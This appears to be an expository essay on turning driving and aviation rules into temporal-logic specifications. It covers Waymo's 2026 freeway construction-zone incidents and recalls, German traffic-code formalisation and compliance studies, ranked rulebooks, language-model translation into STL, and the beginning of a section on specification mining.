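The rules of driving are hard to write out partly because drivers often know what to do without being able to say how they know. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) contrast human drivers, who decide intuitively and case by case in ethically ambiguous situations, with automated vehicles, whose designers have to fix the trade-offs for every vehicle at once. They asked 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories of reasons, ranging from moral principles to the details of steering and braking. To turn this list into a formula, designers would also need to state how much each reason counts at a given moment, which drivers judge by feel.

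Aviation has a similar problem. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek et al., 2023), some official requirements refer to what a pilot with a certain level of skill can do, and engineers currently cannot formalise these requirements.

Traffic law is already written down, but it was written for human readers and leaves a good deal to their common sense. Sogokon and colleagues imagine replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout Britain's Highway Code. The result would still be ambiguous. It would require "reasonable care", for example, and what counts as reasonable depends on social norms that can change. In a driving test, the examiner interprets the rules and watches for violations of that interpretation. The examiner is in effect a runtime monitor whose specification nobody has written down.

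Even short rules can contain a large gap. The British Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words, which Sogokon and colleagues consider impractical to formalise in full. They describe a project in which Webster and colleagues formalised three passages for an unmanned aircraft. One of them requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left "unless told otherwise". With a proposition for "told otherwise", the translation into temporal logic is easy:

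G((near aerodrome ∧ turning ∧ ¬told otherwise) → turning left).

But somebody then has to define that proposition by specifying things a pilot rarely needs to ask: who may tell the aircraft otherwise, over which channel, and how long the instruction lasts.

### Local customs and tolerated breaches

Some rules also change from place to place. People tend to pass each other on the right in countries that drive on the right, and on the left elsewhere. Participants in the golf cart survey applied the rules of the road indoors. In a corridor where everyone walks in the same direction, those in the pedestrian role preferred the cart to keep to the left, and the reason they gave most often was that faster vehicles belong there. As far as most shoppers know, malls have no such rule. In Britain or Japan, where faster traffic overtakes on the right, participants would probably prefer the cart to keep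 to the right.

Golchoubian and colleagues mention two ways roboticists have handled the custom of keeping right. Kirby and colleagues programmed it as a constraint, which someone must change for another country. Johnson and Kuipers built a robot wheelchair that learned the custom by observing pedestrians.

The written rule may also differ from the one that people accept. Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a video in which an automated car takes a passenger to an important meeting. The road has solid double yellow lines, which forbid crossing, and a cyclist ahead is travelling at half the car's speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

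The written rule requires the car to stay behind the cyclist, perhaps for miles. The experts consistently put safety first but treated compliance with the rule as flexible. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to build a framework that allows limited departures from the law when following it strictly would undermine something more important. The study records what specialists think a car should do, which may not match what ordinary drivers do or what the police tolerate.

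"Never cross the line" is easy to formalise as G ¬(crossing the line). The rule that the experts seem to favour makes an exception for passing a slow cyclist when the opposite lane is clear, but nobody has said how slow the cyclist must be or how much of the lane must be clear. A manufacturer that wrote this exception into its specification would also be stating in advance, in a document that a court could read, that its cars will sometimes break the law. It therefore has a reason to leave the exception unwritten even if its engineers could define it.

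### Law that points to a person

Lawmakers have partly made up for the missing rules by using a good human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles for automated vehicles, which must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, refers to a "competent and careful" driver, and its guidance models this driver numerically. In one version of the model, when another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking.

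Suryana and colleagues explain that such reference models cover a few critical situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane, or the vehicle ahead slows down. The researchers call these situations ethically straightforward because everyone benefits when the car avoids a crash. A system that does better than the model counts as safer than a competent and careful driver. The model specifies the driver's reaction time, but not whether the driver should cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist.

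An American aviation document, quoted by Sogokon and colleagues, refers instead to a whole population of operators. It proposes that the acceptable risk for unmanned aircraft be no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation, counted in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Such a standard can be set without specifying how anyone should fly. But a rate describes a fleet over many hours, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it, and a model checker that searches for a single violating run could not find one.

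A more ambitious proposal is to base the machine's specification on the certification of the human operator it replaces. Sogokon and colleagues trace this idea to earlier work by Webster, Fisher and others. People are allowed to drive or fly once they have passed a test, so a machine that meets the same requirements should arguably be allowed to do so too. Webster and colleagues tried part of this by checking a model of the aircraft's control system against their three formalised passages from the Rules of the Air, as a step towards what they called "human equivalence".

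A licence test leaves out whatever every candidate already knows. An examiner can assume that a 17-year-old understands what roadworks are and why people in bright jackets are standing in the road. The candidate has learned this over many years, without a syllabus. A specification taken from the test would have the same omissions, and a machine does not have those years of experience to fill them. Sogokon and colleagues add that anyone who treats the machine as a human operator may also want to reason about its beliefs, to judge whether its actions were justified. This would require a different kind of logic.

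### Waymo on the California freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, ran into several of these gaps in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the American road safety regulator, describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It updated the software in June and then began to return to the freeways.

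The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

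The next day, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break while clearing debris from another Bay Area freeway, I-280. In this routine manoeuvre, patrol cars slow the traffic and hold it behind them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to the stopped lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

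On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The attempt to pass the patrol cars also contributed to the order. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One recall was for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on its remedy at the end of November.

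The other recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

Traffic law covers all three situations in general terms, but drivers have to supply the rest:

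| Situation | Written rule | Left to understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Construction closure | Obey closure signs and stay out of closed lanes | A row of cones is a barrier even where a car would fit between them, and other hazards seldom justify crossing it |
| Traffic break | Obey the police | Patrol cars holding back traffic are giving an order, although no sign says so, and a gap between them is not an invitation |
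| Officer directing traffic | The officer's directions override signs and lights | The directions still apply when a van hides the officer |

The last row shows how much can depend on a detail of the formula. One might translate the rule as

G(stop signal → stopped),

which means that whenever an officer is signalling the car to stop, the car is stopped. Once something hides the officer, the car no longer detects a signal, and the formula allows it to go. What drivers understand is closer to

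G(stop signal → (stopped U go signal)),

which means that the car stays stopped until the officer waves it on. This is an illustration, as Waymo has not published the rule its software uses. The second formula has a fault of its own, because a car that obeys it will wait forever if the officer leaves without waving it on. Drivers work out that the officer has gone, perhaps because other cars are moving and the traffic lights are working again. To repair the formula, an engineer would have to say what counts as enough evidence.

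In the closures, the rule to avoid hazards conflicts with the rule to stay out of closed lanes, though each is sensible on its own. Waymo says its software sometimes ranked them wrongly. Officers' directions create a similar conflict because, as Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules. A list of rules without an order of priority would not have settled either case.

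California has started to write some rules for machines directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces regulations that let officials close an area to automated vehicles during an incident. Vehicles already inside must leave, and no others may enter. A boundary like this is easy to formalise. It should help with a fire or a flood, but a traffic break to clear debris could be over before anyone has drawn the boundary.

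Even an explicit rule isn't always enough. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that in September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted the arm. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether a later software update had failed to solve the problem, since most of the violations came after the update. Nobody had to infer this rule, so the missing specification explains only some of what went wrong in 2026.

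### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo replied that safety was the foundation of its work and that the recent freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Sataua also reports Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

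Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from today's. Most of the miles were probably on ordinary streets, since Waymo did not offer freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo vehicles crash less often than human drivers. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles,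 but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

These figures don't contradict the DMV. A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still do things that most of them would know not to do, such as driving into a lane where people are working. Waymo is probably safer overall than a careful and competent driver, but it did worse than such a driver would at a row of cones. The crash figures are good evidence of overall safety, but an engineer can't learn from them which behaviour to rule out, and a verifier needs that information.

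### People as the environment

Engineers also have to describe what everyone else on the road may do. As at the crossing, a model that lets people do anything physically possible is too permissive to be useful. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard without delay. On a street with somebody on the pavement every ten metres, there is always a person who could step into that stretch of road. A verifier can therefore find a counterexample at every moment of the drive, and only cars that barely move can pass.

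Engineers could instead assume that people obey the law. This removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses some real dangers, because people cross against the lights and drivers exceed speed limits. If human drivers sometimes cross the double yellow line to pass a cyclist, a proof that assumes oncoming cars stay in their lane doesn't cover those occasions.

Another approach is to learn a model of people from data. Seshia and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes what people do and infers a reward function, a score that those people seem to be trying to maximise. The model then predicts that they will keep maximising it. Its accuracy depends on both the data and the features that the designer chose by hand. If the features include a pedestrian's distance and speed but not whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone, the model can't learn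 that the phone matters.

Rare behaviour is a particular problem. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 turns back suddenly in the middle of the road. A dataset of 10,000 crossings has about a 90% chance of containing no example, and a model trained on it may assign the behaviour a probability close to zero. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If each ride met just one crossing pedestrian, its cars would encounter this behaviour about five times a week.

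How researchers collect the data matters too. Seshia and colleagues have built models of drivers from experiments in driving simulators, but people may drive differently when a mistake hurts nobody. People may also change their behaviour once the machines are in use. Some participants in the golf cart survey said that a cart following them would make them uneasy, so recordings of pedestrians in a mall without carts might poorly predict how people would walk in front of one.

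Seshia and colleagues recommend including the uncertainty in the model itself. The model could give the probability that a pedestrian steps out as a range, such as 1% to 5%, instead of a single figure such as 2%, and the verifier would check the specification for every value in the range. The result would hold for any pedestrian population whose probability falls within it. A very wide range brings back the false alarms, while a narrow one makes the proof depend again on how well the data represent the people the car will meet.

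## Turning traffic law into logical formulas

Many rules of the road are written down, so engineers can try to translate the text before they collect any data. Several researchers in Munich have done this with Germany's road traffic code, the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO). Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases on incomplete evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so it could apply a precise rule once someone has written one.

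### From a sentence to a formula

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, set out a method for translating a rule. They limited themselves to cars on dual carriageways and left out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, traffic signs and poor visibility. The method has three steps:

1. Split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). A rule without a premise applies always.
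2. Find every exception to the rule, negate it, and add it to the premise.
3. Break the premise and the conclusion down into terms that a computer can evaluate from a map and from the positions and speeds of vehicles.

The result has the form G(premise → conclusion).

The rule to "keep as far to the right as possible" has no premise, so it begins as G(keeps right). The exceptions are in another part of the code:

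- On a carriageway with several lanes in one direction, drivers may leave the right-hand lane if the traffic is dense enough to justify it.
- In built-up areas, except on motorways, car drivers may choose their lane freely.
- Outside built-up areas, on carriageways with three lanes in one direction, drivers may stay in the middle lane wherever there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane, "even if only now and then". With more than three lanes, the same applies to the second lane from the right.

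With "wide road" for a carriageway of the third kind, the rule becomes roughly

G((¬dense ∧ ¬(built-up ∧ ¬motorway) ∧ ¬(wide road ∧ vehicles on the right)) → keeps right).

This formula is an illustration, because Esterle and colleagues analysed the rule but left its translation into LTL for later. They also noticed that the third exception contains its own rule that a driver who uses it must still keep out of the leftmost lane.

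A digital map can show whether a vehicle is in a "built-up" area or on a "motorway". But nobody has defined "now and then", and the researchers found no official figure for "dense" traffic that a vehicle could use. For their experiments, they called traffic dense when a car had at least eight others within 20 metres. On a two-lane carriageway, that leaves about nine metres of lane per car, which is close to a traffic jam.

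They did translate the ban on passing on the right:

G((¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)) → ¬passes on the right).

The last term stands for a sequence of events in which one car is behind another, then to its right, then in front of it. LTL can express this by nesting "until" operators. The legal analysis also lists an exception for deceleration lanes, but the formula has no term for it. The exception applies only when traffic on the main carriageway is slow or stationary, so "dense" may cover most of those cases.

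### Terms that the law leaves open

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the work into codification and concretisation. Codification turns a legal sentence into a formula whose terms may still be undefined, and concretisation defines those terms. They consider concretisation the harder part and use overtaking to show why.

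Neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind it, defines overtaking. Rizaldi and colleagues count a manoeuvre as overtaking only if the car changes lane, passes the other vehicle and returns to its original lane. Esterle and colleagues instead follow a 1968 German court ruling that passing is enough. A driver who pulls out just in front of a faster car, passes a lorry and then stays in the left lane has overtaken by the court's definition but not by Rizaldi's. A monitor that used Rizaldi's definition to detect overtaking would therefore not check whether pulling out endangered anyone.

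The code also allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they pass. A court has set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for cars too.

After overtaking, a driver must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote this as

G(merging ↔ safe to return),

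which means that the car begins to move back exactly when there is enough room. They then checked a simulated overtaking manoeuvre by an automated vehicle's controller. It satisfied the other overtaking rules but broke this one, because it did not begin to move back at the first safe moment. It passed once they had replaced ↔ with →, so that the car may merge only when it is safe to return. Esterle and colleagues relaxed the rule in much the same way.

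The relaxed rule is only a safety property, and a car that stays in the left lane forever satisfies it, just as the parked vehicle satisfied the crossing rule. A deadline, such as G(safe to return → F[0,5] merging), would restore the requirement to return, but the law does not specify five seconds. Formal versions of traffic rules may often leave out requirements like this one. In a survey, *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) found that most of the papers they reviewed specify only safety properties.

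Maierhofer and colleagues add a step that lets lawyers validate the rules without knowing any logic. They collect the relevant laws, court decisions and legal commentary, and restate each rule in precise German or English before writing any formulas. They then define the terms and write the formulas in metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time windows to LTL.

Even with advice from lawyers, they had to choose many values themselves:

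| Term | Value used in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Queue of vehicles | The same, at 60 km/h or less |
| "Slightly" faster than the traffic on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Too slow for the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could be doing |
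| Abrupt braking | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Time to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in | 3 seconds |

The paper lists these as "user-defined parameters", so another user could choose other values. With these settings, a driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² on an empty road breaks the rule against unnecessary braking, but wouldn't if the threshold were 3 m/s².

### One formula for the safe distance, many answers

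The StVO requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a formula for this distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated vehicles. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, give it as

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f),

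or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst about that time, namely that the rear car is still accelerating at a. The rear car then brakes at b_r, while the front car has been braking at b_f from the start. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

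Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the reaction time is 1 second, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is

25 + 1 + 27²/8 − 25²/16 = 26 + 91.1 − 39.1 ≈ 78 metres.

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 60.8 and the distance to about 48 metres. So if an engineer assumes 6 m/s² for a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car will follow 30 metres too closely.

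Published studies differ by even more. The next table applies their values to the same two cars. The first two studies use a simpler formula that omits acceleration during the reaction time.

| Source of the values | Reaction time | Acceleration while reacting | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | none | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 9 m |
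| Rizaldi and colleagues, worked example | 1 s | none | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m |
| German rule of thumb | – | – | – | – | 45 m |
| Calculation above, stronger brakes | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| Calculation above, weaker brakes | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m |

The German rule of thumb is to keep a distance in metres equal to half the speed in kilometres per hour. Reimann and colleagues chose the rear car's braking rate so that the RSS formula would roughly reproduce this rule. They fitted the formula to a distance they already thought was right, rather than using it to work out the distance.

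Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant, to prove that their safe-distance checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a distance exactly when the two cars will not collide, provided that they react and brake as assumed. The proof holds for any braking rates one enters, including rates that no real car could achieve, so better mathematics would not settle which rates to use. Engineers can estimate missing thresholds from recorded driving, but this goes beyond the text of the law.

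### How often drivers break the formalised rules

Once a rule is written as a formula, a monitor can check recorded traffic against it. Esterle and colleagues used data from one merging site in Germany and one in China, both in the INTERACTION dataset. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds, from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

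| Rule | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge alternately where a lane ends | INTERACTION | Broken by about 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | INTERACTION | Broken about 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | INTERACTION | Broken in about one lane change in four at both sites |
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | highD | Obeyed by 63% of vehicles |
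| Speed limits | highD | Obeyed by 78% |
| No unnecessary braking | highD | Obeyed by 95% |
| No illegal passing on the right | highD | Obeyed by 99% |
| All eight rules tested | highD | Obeyed by 37% |

The two results for following distance are not comparable. The first is a share of time, while the second counts a vehicle as a violator even if it was too close only for a moment. The studies also used different reaction times, 1 second in the first and 0.3 seconds in the second.

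The safe distance in the highD test rises quickly when a car approaches a slower one, which may explain why so many drivers failed. Two cars at 90 km/h need only 9 metres between them, but with the same values, a driver at 126 km/h behind a car at 90 km/h needs 42 metres.

The violations were spread across many drivers. 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, and the shares that broke each rule add up to only about 65%, so very few vehicles can have broken more than one. Three of the eight rules were never broken, mainly because the recordings contained no situations that tested them. For example, no traffic jam required drivers to clear a lane for emergency vehicles.

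High scores at junctions can be misleading for the same reason. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, tested their formulas on drone recordings of two German junctions with priority signs. About 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, but most did so trivially because they never passed a stop sign. Compliance among those that did must have been much lower. Many of the drivers who failed rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on it or just beyond it. The formula required a standstill of three seconds, so a driver who stopped completely for two seconds would also fail. The study left out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. Police signals were among the situations that later caused trouble for Waymo.

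A high failure rate may mean that drivers break the law, that the researchers chose a bad threshold, or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues say that a rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula, and they found mistakes in their definitions by checking them against the recordings. For rates like 8% or 37%, the data alone don't show which explanation is right. The Chinese figures are harder still to interpret because the formulas express German law.

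Reimann and colleagues had a similar experience with ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, which describes dangerous situations on motorways. The standard treats "deceleration" as a difference in speed between two vehicles, and formulas that followed this definition missed a significant number of dangerous encounters in the highD recordings. After the researchers also counted vehicles that were actually slowing down and loosened the conditions on the vehicles' positions, the formulas detected over 96% of the encounters. The researchers could check these formulas against their own measure of danger, but there is no such independent measure of what is lawful under traffic law.

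These results matter for the environment model E as well as for Φ. A proof that assumes everyone else obeys all eight highD rules would not cover most of the vehicles in those recordings. As for Φ, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that automated vehicles can obey the rules strictly without holding up traffic, because they react faster than people. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that McLachlan and colleagues instead allow cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, because the police tolerate this in practice.

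### When two rules conflict

German traffic law contains at least one apparent contradiction. On motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let drivers from the ending lane in one at a time. The road traffic regulations (StVO) do not make this "zipper merge" an exception to the right of way. Read literally, they require the merging driver and the driver in the continuing lane to give way to each other, so neither moves if both obey.

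People resolve this conflict with a glance or a wave, and when they fail, courts often divide the blame. Esterle and colleagues cite a court ruling that merging drivers may not force their way in, even when the other driver ignores the zipper merge. They call on lawmakers to clarify the rules. In the meantime, they formalised the zipper merge and left formalising the right of way for later, so their formulas avoid the conflict.

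One remedy is to write more exceptions. Manas and colleagues describe a framework in which the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line and an added layer permits cautiously crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle. This applies the second step of Esterle's method to exceptions that may not be in the traffic code. It works for cases that somebody has thought of, but the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

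Engineers can instead rank the rules and have the vehicle break the least important ones. Censi and colleagues introduced such rankings, called rulebooks, in 2019. In the version Manas and colleagues describe, ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians come first, then traffic law, then local customs. A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, which can make two plans impossible to compare. The vehicle then needs another way to choose between them.

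Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank every rule, so that this cannot happen. Their planner compares two possible paths as a dictionary orders words. It looks first at how badly each path violates the top rule, and considers the next rule only if there is a tie. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The numbers show how serious each violation is, with 0 for none:

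| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Read as one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| Passes it but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 012 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 013 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 050 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 140 |

The first path ranks best. The last column shows why a computer can handle such a ranking efficiently. If the violations are written as the digits of a single number, with the most important rule first, the best path has the smallest number. Halder and colleagues do this in binary, so they can use ordinary optimisation software that minimises one quantity.

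The example also required a new measure of robustness. The first two paths leave the lane by the same distance at their worst moment, so the standard measure gives them the same score. The new measure also takes into account how long a violation lasts.

One weakness of a strict ranking is that a trivial difference in an important rule can outweigh a huge difference in a lesser one. A path that violates the important rule by 3.005 and the lesser one by 100 would rank above a path that violates them by 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. Somebody has to choose the limits of the bands, which adds more numbers that are not in the law.

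Bands do not fix the other weakness. A gain of one band in progress still justifies any departure from the lane, as long as there is no collision. This seems reasonable when a car is stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. But if the rule against entering closed lanes also ranked below progress, a car whose own lane was blocked would drive between the cones, much as Waymo's cars did. The right order depends on the situation. Mehdipour and colleagues reported in 2023 that there was no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such ranked rules.

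Halder and colleagues treat deliberate rule-breaking as a last resort. The vehicle first looks for a path that obeys every rule, then tries to repair one that doesn't. It plans a violation only if both attempts fail, and the researchers recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve the plan. Without approval, the vehicle carries out an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

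### Translation by language models

Most of this research covers small parts of the law, such as the rules for driving on motorways. Manas and colleagues call it daunting to formalise the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep the formulas up to date. Language models could reduce the work, and researchers have begun to measure how well the models translate English into temporal logic.

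Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model to produce STL formulas in stages. Suppose the requirement is that within half an hour an aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more. The model works out the structure of the sentence, but it leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software, which converts half an hour to 1,800 seconds, the altitude to 3,048 metres and the speed to 102.89 metres per second. The model then assembles the formula

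F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89).

An answer counts as correct only if it matches a reference formula, apart from small numerical differences and the order of terms joined by "and" or "or". On an older set of English requirements, from a 2022 project called DeepSTL, the results were as follows:

| System | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| DeepSTL (2022) | 20% |
| KGST (2025) | 45% |
| RESTL (2026) | 60% |
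| Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions and examples | 66% |
| ReasonSTL, simplified version (2026) | 81% |

Progress has been fast, but the 81% probably overstates the system's accuracy. A fixed grammar generated the DeepSTL sentences, so a model trained on them can learn their patterns. On a new, more realistic set by Ye and colleagues, which includes physical units and calculations, the full system got 51% of the English formulas and 47% of the Chinese ones right.

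Matching a reference formula can also be too strict a test, because two different formulas may mean the same thing. When people judged a sample of the English answers by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 26% to 53%, level with ReasonSTL. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, ReasonSTL scored 54% and Claude 53%. Newer general models may do better, but at these rates nearly half of the formulas are wrong, and someone who can read temporal logic has to check each one.

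Some of the errors come from ambiguity in the English. "The temperature rises above 80 degrees" can refer to the moment the temperature crosses 80 degrees or to the whole time it is above 80. The two readings need different formulas, and a rule that applies only at the moment of crossing may never apply to a machine that was already hot when the recording began.

A program can catch some other errors automatically. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft STL descriptions of dangerous situations for testing automated vehicles. Each clause has to name the vehicle whose motion it may change and the vehicles it may refer to. A type checker tests whether each formula is properly constructed and returns any errors to the model for correction. The system produced at least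 one valid scenario from written descriptions for 11 of the 16 types of situation that the available data could represent. However, a type checker would still accept a properly constructed formula with the wrong speed.

None of these tests used traffic law, where the exceptions to a rule may be several paragraphs away or in a court decision. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the laws relevant to a situation, such as an approaching school bus with flashing lights, and has a language model advise the vehicle. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. As a safer option, they point to methods in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English that a conventional program can translate into MTL. The experts themselves then have to decide what the rules mean,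 and the program only changes the notation.

Even a perfect translator can only work with what the text contains. The engineering requirements in these tests state their thresholds, or at least the figures needed to calculate them. The StVO requires only a "sufficient" distance, and a faithful translation is G(gap ≥ sufficient distance), which no verifier can check. A language model might fill in half the speedometer reading, a rule of thumb from its training data. That may be sensible, but it is a new decision about the rule, and it is easy to overlook in the finished formula. There is no text to translate for unwritten conventions, such as staying out of a gap between patrol cars that are holding back traffic, so engineers have to learn them from what people do.

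## Inferring rules from recorded event sequences

For software, the simplest record of behaviour is an ordered list of events, such as the calls a program makes to a library. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed inferring the rules for using a library from such lists, and gave specification mining its name. Its premise was that "common behavior is often correct behavior". A program in everyday use has presumably passed some tests, so most of what it does should be right even if it still contains bugs.

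### From a trace to a state machine

Their running example is a server that communicates over a network through sockets, the endpoints of connections. The server should create a socket, prepare it with the calls `bind` and `listen`, and call `accept` for each incoming connection. It then reads and writes data, closes that connection, and closes the original socket at the end. The example program has a bug that, under a rare condition, makes it return early and leave the original socket open. Most runs don't trigger the bug, so their traces show the correct order. A miner can learn the rule from those traces, and a verifier that checks every path through the program against the rule can then find the bug.

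The miner works in five steps:

1. Record the calls. A modified version of the program writes down each call with its arguments and result. In the example trace, `socket` returns the number 7, which later calls use to refer to the new socket. Two incoming connections get the numbers 8 and 10.

2. Link the calls that depend on each other. `bind` uses the 7 that `socket` returned, so it cannot come first. The calls on connection 8 have no such link to those on connection 10. An expert has to specify, once for each library, which arguments change the state of an object and which merely use it.

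3. Extract scenarios. The user names a call of interest, here `accept`, and the tool collects a limited number of linked calls around each occurrence. It drops details that link nothing, such as buffer sizes, and replaces the numbers with standard names, say x for the socket and y for the connection. Otherwise connections 8 and 10 would look like two different kinds of behaviour.

4. Learn a weighted automaton. An existing learning program builds an automaton that accepts the scenarios, and merges states that are likely to continue in the same way. This step generalises. After a few examples of reading and writing, the automaton may allow any number of reads and writes. Each edge carries a weight, which records how often the scenarios use it.

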